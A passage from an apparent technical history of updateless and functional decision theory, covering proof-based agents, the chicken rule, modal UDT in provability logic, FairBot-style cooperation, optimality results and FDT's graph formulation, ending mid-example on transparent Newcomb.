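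Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem, but Slepnev pointed out that the theorem shouldn't be necessary. He suspected that it appeared because the agent treats its options unequally, needing a proof to choose C but choosing D by default. Nisan later found a proof without Löb's theorem, and also showed that the agent still reaches the better outcome when C and D swap roles. Another exchange led Nisan to withdraw a claim that the agent was built from a computable function. If the agent were computable, a proof in Peano arithmetic could reproduce the calculation and show what it chooses, and one of the first two rules would then apply.

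Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (March 2012) is computable and has no preset limit. The agent works as follows:

1. Search for proofs of "A() = a implies U() = u" until there is at least one for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one of "A() ≠ a". If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the best payoff found in step 1.

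Suppose action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, but in step 1 the agent finds a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. The proof must contain its conclusion, which includes the code of U, so L is probably greater than the length of that code. The natural proof that action 2 yields 10 only requires reading the code, so a search up to length 10^L will find it. Together, the two proofs show that A() ≠ 2. In step 2 the agent would then return 2, and its system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system is sound, the agent never finds the spurious proof in step 1.

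One reader asked why the second search had to be so much longer than the first. Nesov answered that if the second search went only to length L + 1, two conflicting conditionals might have proofs of almost the same length, and there would be little reason to trust the shorter one. With a limit of 10^L, any rival proof has to be exponentially longer. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, and said the larger limit mainly offered reassurance and made results about the agent easier to prove.

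The agent can fail when spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than natural ones, although Slepnev hadn't found a problem where this happens. The guarantee also depends on how the programmer writes U, because another program that returns the same value might need a much longer natural proof. Slepnev accepted this because he didn't want to treat all world programs that return the same value as the same decision problem.

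Several people hoped that proof length could separate genuine conditionals from spurious ones in general. A commenter on the oracle model suggested rejecting "P implies Q" if there is a shorter proof that P is false or that Q is true. Slepnev replied that someone could design a formal system to make chosen proofs longer, so the test would depend on the system's details. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* later gave a case where the intuitively wrong conditional has a short proof and the right one has only long proofs.

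### Agents that know their own search order

Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied how an agent with an oracle behaves if it has no chicken rule. The agent has a finite number of actions, each with a fixed payoff that Peano arithmetic can prove. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in order, asking the oracle whether there is a proof that the action yields each one. It records the first payoff that the oracle confirms. Once it has a payoff for every action, it takes the action with the highest. The agent's code contains the lists, so Peano arithmetic can prove facts about their order.

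The recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first on the list. If the oracle confirms a false payoff, Peano arithmetic proves two different payoffs for the action, and so proves that the agent doesn't take it. Peano arithmetic then proves every conditional of the form "if the agent takes this action, the payoff is X", so the oracle will already have confirmed the first payoff on the list.

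Benson-Tilsen uses Löb's theorem to derive the agent's choice from these two numbers for each action. With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse one exactly when its true payoff and the first payoff on its list are both higher than the first payoff on the better action's list. For the $5 and $10 problem, this gives:

| First payoff checked for $5 | First payoff checked for $10 | The agent takes |
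|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 100 | 1 | $5 |
| 0 | 1 | $10 |
| 100 | 100 | $10 |

In the last row, both lists start with a payoff that is higher than the agent can get. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would record 100 for that action. It would then take an action for which it had recorded 100 and get less than 100. That would mean Peano arithmetic had proved a falsehood, so this never happens, and the agent records the true payoffs.

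If payoffs can be arbitrarily large, only this kind of ordering guarantees the best action in every case. Suppose instead that at least one list starts with an amount the agent could receive. The other lists all start at least as high as the lowest-starting one, so if another action pays more than that lowest starting figure, the agent will never take the action whose list starts lowest, even if it pays far more than all the others. Benson-Tilsen concludes that, for this class of agents, playing chicken is the only way to be sure of winning.

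The theorem covers only agents with an oracle and a simple, known search order. Benson-Tilsen calls it small evidence that agents who know all logical consequences may have to restrict their self-knowledge. He was not satisfied with the chicken rule. It looks like deliberate self-sabotage, and an agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule. It also has no straightforward equivalent for agents that use probabilities.

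### Observations, uncertainty and other players

In the basic model, A takes no input, so it can't respond to observations. A designer can fix this by making each "action" a whole policy, which gives UDT1.1 with proofs in place of the module. For Dai's numbered copies, A() could return one of the four maps from numbers to letters, and U would return 20 if the map gives different letters for 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. S proves a payoff for each map, and the agent picks one of the two that yield 20.

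The world program also has to include chance. In counterfactual mugging, U would run both outcomes of the coin toss and return the average balance. The designer has to know the world's code and the probabilities, because the agent cannot represent uncertainty about either.

The agent also gives up if S can't prove an exact payoff for some action. One reader suggested counting such actions as worth zero. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then run but was reluctant to call its choice optimal. He hoped the worlds in which the agent never gives up would roughly match the "fair" problems, in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action, though he had no strong argument for this. In August 2012 Fallenstein proposed a different model that assigns prior probabilities to logical statements.

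The oracle is impossible to build, since no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Versions without an oracle need either a time limit or natural proofs that are short enough to find.

Slepnev had no solution for games between agents with different payoffs. In the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, each agent can prove that both choose the same action, because they run the same code with the same aim. If one player gets slightly more than the other for mutual cooperation, the two programs maximise different quantities, and this proof no longer works. To predict that the other player will cooperate, an agent would have to prove that the other's search won't find a higher payoff for defecting. That would require their shared formal system to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

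Slepnev also had a more general reason to doubt that a utility-maximising algorithm of this kind could work in every game. Such an algorithm would provide a unique solution to every bargaining problem, which he considered extremely unlikely given the literature on game theory.

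## 2014 to 2016: UDT written in provability logic

Slepnev's oracle model gives exact results, but no computer can run it. The versions a computer can run depend on the lengths of particular proofs. In 2014 Slepnev found a setting that avoids both problems for simple enough decision problems. He wrote the agent and the world as formulas of provability logic, a small formal language for claims about what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove. A computer can determine whether these formulas are true, and so what the agent does. Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and others then used this setting to prove theorems about where UDT succeeds and fails.

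### Programs that cooperate because of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had already applied the method to programs that read each other's source code and then play a single round. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is safe, but it defects against a program that behaves the same but is written slightly differently. The paper's alternative, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

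Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks consistent. PA can establish from their code that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that they cooperate. Slepnev had found this result earlier, in an unpublished draft. The two programs don't need the same code or even the same programming language.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would gain more by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PrudentBot needs PA+1 because PA alone can't prove that FairBot meets this condition. FairBot defects against a defector because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates,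 and PA can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

Barasz and colleagues call programs of this kind modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about its opponent's behaviour are provable. Two of the researchers wrote software that computes how modal agents play against each other.

### The box and the fixed point theorem

Logicians have studied provability logic since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. The standard system, GL, is named after Gödel and Löb. It adds one symbol, the box, to ordinary propositional logic, and □p means "PA proves p". The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means "PA is inconsistent" and ¬□⊥ means "PA is consistent".

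As Fallenstein explains in *A primer on provability logic*, GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. One can therefore prove something about GL by reasoning about PA, and vice versa.

An agent that searches for proofs about its own action corresponds to a formula that refers to itself, such as p ↔ □¬p, where ↔ means "exactly when". The fixed point theorem covers these cases. If p appears only inside boxes in a formula F(p), then there is a formula H, without the letter p, for which GL proves H ↔ F(H). Any two such formulas H are provably equivalent, so the self-referential definition has exactly one solution. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* emphasises that there is an explicit procedure for finding H.

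One can do the calculation by hand with a technique named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. It uses levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At any level, □X is true exactly when X is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement of the form □X is true there, even □⊥. At all higher levels □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at level 0.

For p ↔ □¬p, the box is true at level 0, so p is true there. At every later level p is false, because □¬p would require ¬p to be true at level 0, and it isn't. The sentence □⊥ is also true only at level 0, so it is the fixed point.

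Because p appears only inside boxes, its value at each level depends only on lower levels, so there is a single solution. The value of a formula without letters stops changing once the level number reaches the nesting depth of its boxes, and this settled value is the formula's actual truth value. PA proves the formula if it is true at every level, and PA+n proves it if it is true at every level from n upwards.

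A computer can therefore evaluate any such formula in finite time, although no computer can decide every question in arithmetic. Arbital's *Provability logic* attributes the difference to GL's language, which makes only limited use of phrases such as "for every number". Provability logic with unrestricted use of such phrases is undecidable.

### From a program to a fixed point

*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to turn a program with an oracle into a formula. Its example has two actions and two outcomes:

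```
U():
    if A() = 1: return 10
    otherwise:  return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10": return 1
    if PA proves "A() = 2 implies U() = 10": return 2
    return 2
```

Let a stand for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the world yields 10". PA can prove two facts by inspecting the code:

u ↔ a

a ↔ □(a → u)

The agent's second test doesn't appear because the agent returns 2 whether or not that test succeeds. Replacing u with a in the second line gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a for any a, so the right-hand side and a are both true at every level. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

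Suppose the agent gets 10 for action 2 instead. Then u ↔ ¬a, and the agent's formula becomes a ↔ □(a → ¬a), which is equivalent to a ↔ □¬a. The fixed point is □⊥, which is false, so the agent takes action 2 and again gets 10. PA can't prove that the agent takes action 2, because it would have to prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency.

Slepnev had worked through these cases in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the post that introduced the approach. He called the relation between a and u "logical causality". The agent makes u true whenever it can, though neither formula causes the other.

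### The definition of modal UDT

In Fallenstein's general definitions, a decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, that specify how the outcome depends on the agent's action. A decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, that specify how the action depends on the problem. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. The letters for outcomes may appear only inside boxes in a decision theory, but a decision problem has no such restriction. The definitions differ because a world program can run the agent, but an agent that tried to run the world would start an endless loop, so it has to reason about the world through proofs. The fixed point theorem implies that every decision theory takes exactly one action in every decision problem.

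Modal UDT is the decision theory that follows this procedure:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves that taking this action implies this outcome, take the action and stop.
3. If no action provably implies any outcome, take a default action.

Let Ai mean "the agent takes action i" and Uj mean "outcome j occurs", with outcome 1 the best. For any action i other than the default, Ai is true exactly when, for some j, □(Ai → Uj) is true and the corresponding formula is false for every outcome-action pair earlier in the search. Slepnev's original version first collects all the provable pairs, then picks the one with the best outcome. It makes the same choice if ties go to the earlier action.

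Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, a set of slides, applies the method to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Let A mean that the agent takes one box. The agent gets the $1,000 exactly when A is false, and the $1,000,000 exactly when A is true. The search begins with the best conceivable outcome, getting both amounts:

- "Taking one box yields both" is provable only if PA proves ¬A, since the agent would have to take both boxes to get the $1,000.
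- "Taking both boxes yields both" is provable only if PA proves A.
- "Taking one box yields only the million" is always provable.

The agent takes one box if the first or third test is the first to succeed, and both boxes if the second is. The levels give:

| Level | □¬A | □A | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | one box |
| 1 | false | true | both boxes |
| 2 and above | false | false | one box |

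The settled value is the real one, so the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

In February 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a short program that carries out such calculations for modal UDT. They ran it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the closed box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. The program's answer contradicted a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard, and they then found a mistake in the proof.

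### Why the chicken rule is no longer needed

Slepnev's oracle model needed a separate rule to exclude spurious proofs, the chicken rule, which made the agent take any action that its system proved it wouldn't take. Modal UDT gets the same protection by searching for the best outcome first. Suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't take action i. PA would then prove that action i implies every outcome, including the best one, so the agent would take action i in the first round of its search unless an earlier action also provably led to the best outcome. If the agent took action i, PA would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system can't do. The agent must therefore take the earlier action, and it gets the best outcome.

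The implicit rule applies at level 0 of the Newcomb table, where PA "proves" that the agent won't take one box, and the agent takes one box. Benson-Tilsen's agents were safe under a similar condition, when each of their lists started with a payoff higher than any they could get.

Slepnev first suggested that modal UDT can't prove any spurious conditionals, but Fallenstein corrected this in a comment on Slepnev's post. If an agent can take $5 or $10 and considers the $10 first, PA proves that it takes the $10. PA also proves that the agent doesn't take the $5, and therefore that if it took the $5, it would get $10. This conditional is spurious but harmless, because the agent already gets the best outcome. Fallenstein's corrected version guarantees that the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious conditionals.

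The protection requires a finite list of outcomes with a best one to start from. Demski pointed out in the same discussion that an agent that uses probabilities may still need a chicken rule. If it were certain that it wouldn't take some action, calculating that action's expected utility would mean dividing by zero.

### The optimality theorem

Slepnev had hoped to show that UDT does well on "fair" problems, in which only the agent's action affects the outcome. Fallenstein made this condition precise by defining a problem as provably extensional if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This holds whenever the letters for the agent's actions appear only outside boxes, as they do when the world simply runs the agent.

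Problems that refer to proofs about the agent can violate the condition. Suppose one agent always takes action 1 and another takes action 1 exactly when PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so both take action 1, but PA can prove this only of the first agent. A world that rewards an agent for provably taking action 1 will therefore reward only the first.

In November 2014 Fallenstein proved this theorem:

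**For every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT, if it searches for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get in that problem.**

In a provably extensional problem, each action i leads to one outcome, f(i), whichever agent takes it. Let φ be the statement that lists all these facts: action 1 leads to f(1), action 2 leads to f(2), and so on. Let j be the best outcome on the list and i the first action that leads to it. The proof has two steps:

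1. PA+φ proves that if the agent takes action i, it gets outcome j. This follows from φ and from the fact that GL proves the problem extensional. The search therefore stops at this pair, if it hasn't stopped earlier.
2. The search can't stop earlier with a worse result. If it stops at another pair, the agent takes the corresponding action, and PA+φ has proved that this action yields the corresponding outcome. PA+φ is sound, so the agent really gets that outcome. The search runs from best to worst, so the outcome is at least as good as j, and no agent can do better than j.

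Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein had already proved a more complicated version for agents that search proofs only up to a fixed length.

The theorem is limited because φ encodes which action is best, so a designer who could write φ would already know the answer. Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein proved in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. This version compares modal UDT with any other modal decision theory, T. If modal UDT's proof system can prove what T does in a provably extensional problem and what outcome T gets, then modal UDT gets an outcome at least as good. Once the system has proved that T takes action i and gets outcome j, extensionality implies that modal UDT would also get j by taking i. Modal UDT's search then stops at that action and outcome, or at another pair whose outcome is at least as good.

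Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that a designer doesn't need a special axiom for each problem. Every formula of this kind settles at some level, and PA+n proves or refutes any formula that has settled by level n, so searching in PA+n is enough if n is sufficiently large. The designer has to trust that these systems are consistent, but doesn't have to know anything about the best action. The same result holds for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule. No single n is large enough for every problem.

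### "Evil" problems

The LessWrong commenter drnickbone had argued that every decision theory fails on some fair problem. Fallenstein turned the argument into a construction in provability logic. For a given decision theory T, the "evil" problem contains a formula for the action that T takes in that same problem. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes this action and the best outcome if it takes any other. The definition is circular, but the fixed point theorem guarantees a solution.

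T cannot act differently from itself, so it always gets the second-best outcome. A simple agent that always takes a different action from T gets the best outcome. The problem is provably extensional because the agent's own action appears only outside boxes.

This is compatible with the optimality theorem because the version of modal UDT that succeeds can differ from problem to problem. Each problem has such a version, but every version fails on some problem. In the evil problem for modal UDT with PA, with two actions and only the two outcomes above, the level calculation shows that the PA version settles on action 1 from level 2 onwards. PA+2 can therefore prove that the PA version takes action 1, so the version that searches in PA+2 takes action 2 and gets the best outcome, although it has an evil problem of its own.

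Christiano thought that randomising might help if the world couldn't observe the agent's random numbers. But drnickbone had already described an evil problem for such agents, which offers several options and rewards the one that T is least likely to choose. Christiano also argued that the victim of an evil problem does worse because the question is slightly too hard for it and its rival has longer to think, not because it reasons badly. The UDT agent could do just as well as its rival if someone told it what the rival decides. The improved theorem makes this argument exact for modal agents, since it compares modal UDT only with theories whose behaviour modal UDT can prove.

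### Worlds that predict the agent

The theorem doesn't cover worlds that predict the agent by proof. LaVictoire and Herreshoff found a pair of very simple problems for which no modal decision theory is good enough. The agent chooses between a and b, and the outcome is either good or bad:

- In the first problem, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent takes a.
- In the second problem, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent takes b.

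No modal decision theory succeeds in both problems, although an agent that always takes a succeeds in the first and one that always takes b succeeds in the second. At level 0 every box is true, whatever it contains. A modal decision theory refers to the problem only inside boxes, so at level 0 it takes the same action in both problems. If this action is a, "the agent takes b" is false at level 0 in the second problem. PA proves only what is true at every level, so it doesn't prove that the agent takes b, and the outcome is bad. If the action is b, the agent fails in the first problem for the same reason.

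The result concerns what PA can prove about an agent, which may differ from what the agent does. A decision theory could take a in the first problem and b in the second and still get a bad outcome in one of them, because PA couldn't rule out the behaviour at level 0.

Modal UDT also does badly in the proof-based Newcomb's problem that Fallenstein and Soares tested with their program. If the agent checks one-boxing before two-boxing, it finds no proof that either choice leads to any particular payoff, so it takes its default action. The closed box is empty whatever the default is, because PA can't prove that the agent takes one box. The agent gets $1,000 if its default is to take both boxes and nothing if its default is to take one. An agent that always takes one box, without searching for proofs, gets $1,000,000.

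### Counterfactuals from impossible worlds

In another of Fallenstein's examples, modal UDT finds a proof about every action and still seems to choose wrongly. The agent has two actions. Action 2 always leads to the second-best outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst outcome.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. PA is consistent, so it doesn't prove that this agent will do something else. Modal UDT takes action 2. The levels explain why:

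| Level | PA "proves" the agent doesn't take action 1 | The agent takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | action 1 | worst |
| 1 and above | no | action 2 | second-best |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA is assumed to be inconsistent and so proves everything. Action 1 has the worst outcome there, so PA proves that taking action 1 implies the worst outcome. The agent therefore rejects action 1 and takes action 2.

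Fallenstein traces the error to the chicken rule, which is implicit in modal UDT. The agent evaluates an action by considering the worlds consistent with PA's axioms in which it takes that action. If the agent doesn't actually take the action, these are worlds in which PA proves that the agent won't take it. The rule ensures that such worlds exist, so the agent has something to reason about. But it is strange to use them to judge what would have happened, and in this example utility is lower in exactly those worlds.

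A version of modal UDT that searches in PA+1 solves this problem, because it ignores level 0. But it fails in the same way if the world's condition also refers to proofs in PA+1.

How troubling evil problems are depends on the standard of comparison. The optimality theorem is about whether a different agent would have done better in the same problem. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein calls this a physical counterfactual and contrasts it with the logical one, which is about whether the same agent would have done better by taking a different action. The logical counterfactual seems to be the one people care about, but it is harder to analyse. Evil problems are less troubling by the logical standard, because if the victim had chosen differently, the problem would have changed too, and the victim would still have got the second-best outcome.

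The logical standard works less well for action 1. Fallenstein had shown that modal UDT chooses well, according to its own conditionals, if PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. If PA can't prove what an action leads to, as when the reward depends on whether PA is consistent, the designer can at least tell from the missing proofs that the agent may choose badly. In this example PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, so the designer can't detect the problem this way, but PA's conditional about action 1 is intuitively false.

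### Searching in stronger and stronger systems

Another weakness of modal UDT is that when it looks for ways to get the second-best outcome, it can't use the fact that its search for ways to get the best one failed. PA can't prove that a search failed, because that would mean proving its own consistency. "Escalating" modal UDT therefore uses a stronger system for each new search: PA+1, then PA+2 and so on. Each system can prove that the earlier ones are consistent, and so that the earlier searches found nothing.

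LaVictoire conjectured, incorrectly, that PA+m could always predict such an agent in simple problems if m is larger than the number of searches the agent makes. In the counterexample, the agent chooses between α and β, and α yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β. PA+100 can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out a world in which PA proves that PA+100 is inconsistent. In that world, PA would prove that PA+100 proves everything, including that the agent takes β. The agent would then have a proof that α yields 10, and would take α. PA+100 therefore can't prove that the agent takes β.

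In a similar problem, the escalating agent gets less than an agent that always takes α. One suggested remedy was to give the predictor, as axioms, every true statement of the form "all numbers have property X", where a computer can check X for any given number. These axioms include the consistency of PA and of every PA+n. But no program can list all these axioms, so the predictor would again be an idealised device.

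### Observations and policies

The agents described so far receive no input. In his slides, Slepnev adds observations by using a separate formula for the agent's response to each one. His example is a variant of the forgetful driver's problem in which the driver gets home only if she continues at the first junction and leaves the road at the second. At each junction she sees the result of a fresh coin toss.

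Let A1 mean "continue on heads" and A2 mean "continue on tails". Together they specify a policy. The four possible pairs of tosses are equally likely:

| First toss | Second toss | The driver gets home if |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | never |
| heads | tails | A1 is true and A2 is false |
| tails | heads | A1 is false and A2 is true |
| tails | tails | never |

The agent first looks for a policy that provably gets her home in all four cases, then in exactly three, then in two, then in one. She finds none until the last round, where continuing on heads and leaving on tails provably works in one case. This gives her a 25% chance of getting home, the best possible.

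Modal UDT also pays in counterfactual mugging if the predictor runs the agent's program, because PA can then prove the average balances from the UDT1 calculation.

In this setting the agent is updateless because of how the designer states the problem. It chooses a whole policy before it uses any observation, as in UDT1.1. The prior is the list of cases and their weights, and the agent has no beliefs to update. In the comments on Slepnev's post, Demski noted that the outcomes can be expected values, so the method can handle chance, but that exact expected values are usually too hard to calculate in complicated problems. He suggested that the agent could look for provable minimums instead.

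The agent is not updateless about mathematics. It relies on everything its formal system can prove, and it can't represent uncertainty about a statement it hasn't proved. LaVictoire was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" for another reason. The agent fails in problems with proof-based predictors, where the philosophical idea behind UDT suggests it should succeed.

### How far the model reaches

In *algorithmic formalization of fdt*, a LessWrong reader asked for a program that takes a decision problem and returns an answer, as a chess program does with a position. Jessica Taylor pointed to Fallenstein and Soares's program, but added that modal UDT as stated needs a hypercomputer, a hypothetical machine that can compute things no real computer can. The program works for problems that someone has already translated into provability logic, but for an arbitrary world program, the agent would need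 an oracle to find out what PA can prove.

Slepnev later made a similar assessment. He was happy to have thought of modal UDT, which he called "a local peak in the space of ideas", but he didn't expect it to lead any further. He wrote that our world looks like a cellular automaton rather than a modal formula, and that a useful decision theory has to work in such a world. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. He gave this as the reason for research on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

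A reader wondered what would happen if two of these agents, with access to provability oracles, were placed in Conway's Game of Life and each tried to fill the grid with a different kind of pattern. Slepnev expected that neither could predict the other and that both would fail to find enough conditionals to choose an action. The reader took the results on modal agents as a sign that a theory for single agents might be enough to explain cooperation, but Slepnev thought people should give up this hope. The two agents would also have to agree on which division of the grid counts as cooperation, and game theory doesn't settle that either.

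## 2014 onwards: functional decision theory and its relation to UDT

Modal UDT replaced the mathematical intuition module with proofs. Over the same years, other researchers writing about UDT for academic readers kept probabilities and drew the logical connections between agent and world as arrows in a graph. The best-known theory from this work is functional decision theory (FDT). It is so close to UDT that the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, on the podcast AXRP (2021), treated the two as names for a single theory that nobody had fully formalised.

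### Hintze's formula

In 2014 Daniel Hintze compared UDT with its rivals in a thesis at Arizona State University, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*. He wrote UDT as

UDT(s) = argmax_f Σ U(Oi) × P("UDT := f: s ↦ a" □→ Oi)

Here s is what the agent has observed, f is a map from observations to actions a, and "argmax" picks the f with the highest sum over the possible outcomes Oi. The boxed arrow means "if this were so, then", so each probability is the chance of an outcome if UDT implemented f. The rule is UDT1.1 with the boxed arrow in place of the module M.

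Hintze's formula for TDT is

TDT(s) = argmax_a Σ U(Oi) × P("TDT(s) := a" □→ Oi | s)

A TDT agent compares actions instead of maps. It also conditions on its observation (the "| s" at the end), so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem shows the UDT formula at work. A driver finds you dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city for $1,000, which you can pay only on arrival. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Hintze for the point that EDT and CDT agents die here. Once in the city, neither would see any reason to pay, so neither can honestly promise to. A UDT agent compares two maps:

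Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

Refuse on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

The figures depend on the assumption that the driver's judgement varies with f. That assumption is implicit in the boxed arrow, and the formula gives no way to calculate how the judgement depends on f.

### Policy selection and logical counterfactuals

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein present UDT as a combination of two separate ideas, policy selection and logical counterfactuals. They argue for policy selection on the grounds that an agent that compares policies can always choose to respond to each observation as an updating agent would, so it has all of an updating agent's options and some others.

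A CDT agent would not fully acquire logical counterfactuals by editing its own code. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that it would repair its behaviour only in problems that begin after the repair, which leaves it vulnerable to anyone who already has its original code. For example, suppose a CDT agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If it can edit its code before the copying, it will make itself cooperate. If it can edit its code only after the copying, it will leave the code alone and both copies will defect, because it treats the copy's decision about editing as independent of its own.

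They therefore sketch a "graphical UDT", whose world model is a graph with logical as well as causal arrows. One node represents the agent's algorithm. The agent sets this node to each policy in turn, carries the change through the graph, and returns the policy with the highest expected utility. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a shorter paper by Soares and Fallenstein, gives the same procedure with actions in place of policies.

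All the difficulty lies in building the graph. The builder has to recognise every physical process that runs the agent's algorithm, even one written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. Finding exact copies isn't enough either. In one example, the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0, then:

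Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should cooperate. If the builder left out the arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent, the opponent would cooperate with some fixed probability q. Cooperating would then be worth 2q and defecting 2q + 1, so the agent would defect.

Soares and Fallenstein also had no rule for how far a change in the output of the agent's algorithm should spread. If the algorithm returned something else, a program that refers to it would clearly change too, but it is less clear what would happen to the decisions of someone who relies on a rough model of the agent.

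Proof search needs no graph, but it can go wrong when an agent uses it to reason about a program other than itself. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and someone asks proof-based UDT for the best action available to a program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the search considers Med before High, it picks Med. The chicken rule implicit in proof-based UDT prevents this error only when an agent reasons about itself.

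### The FDT formula and its graph

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the graph one of the agent's inputs:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E[ V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ]

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is the graph, x is the observation and V is the utility of the outcome. P includes variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, one of which represents FDT's own output on P, G and x. The agent sets this variable to each action in turn, recomputes everything downstream of it in G, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

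The definition refers to itself, because P and G contain a variable whose name includes P and G. This is harmless because the agent needs only a variable for its output and doesn't have to know the output's value in advance. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares first write the rule with an operator called "true", which would take any logical sentence and change P to show how things would be if the sentence held. They don't know how to define this operator, so they require G instead, just as CDT requires a causal graph. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on FDT, also describes FDT as similar in structure to CDT, except that FDT counts logical dependencies as well.

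The arrows in G represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on that function. If someone in Paris writes down the sum a calculator shows, her note also depends on that sum. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the FDT variable to both the agent's act and the prediction. The FDT agent therefore calculates the same expected values as an EDT agent and takes one box.

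FDT and EDT give different answers in the smoking lesion problem, which resembles Nozick's example of the gene. A lesion makes people love smoking and also causes cancer in 99% of those who have it, while only 1% of people without it get cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and is worth $1,000 to those who love it, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent smokes, but an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion and will probably get cancer.

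In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, people with the lesion and people without it have different utility functions, so they run FDT on different inputs. The agent has the lesion but can't tell which group she is in. Her graph has arrows from the functions' outputs to her act, but no arrows from those outputs to the cancer. Let p be the probability she assigns to having the lesion. Setting her own function's output to "smoke" leaves p unchanged and adds p × $1,000 to her expected utility, so she smokes.

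Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem badly confused and advise philosophers to abandon it. If everyone used EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It arranges four problems in order, from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem, and defends CDT's answer to all of them. It recommends focusing the debate on the second problem, in which the lesion affects people's decision rule instead of their desires. It argues that an FDT agent should smoke here too, and challenges anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem to say where in the series their disagreement with CDT begins. An FDT theorist would presumably answer that it begins where something in the problem depends on what the agent's function returns.

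On this view, a predictor's method matters as well as its accuracy. The philosopher William MacAskill imagined a predictor that goes by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to him, accepts that an FDT agent would take both boxes here, because a prediction based on nationality doesn't depend on the agent's decision function.

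Pearl explained how to find causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The graph G therefore already contains much of what UDT1's module was supposed to work out. Drescher's objection to whoever writes UDT1's world program applies equally to whoever draws G.

### What an FDT agent does with an observation

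The FDT formula has no condition "Obs = x". The observation only determines which variable the agent sets. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, fills the large box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she found the large one empty. Then:

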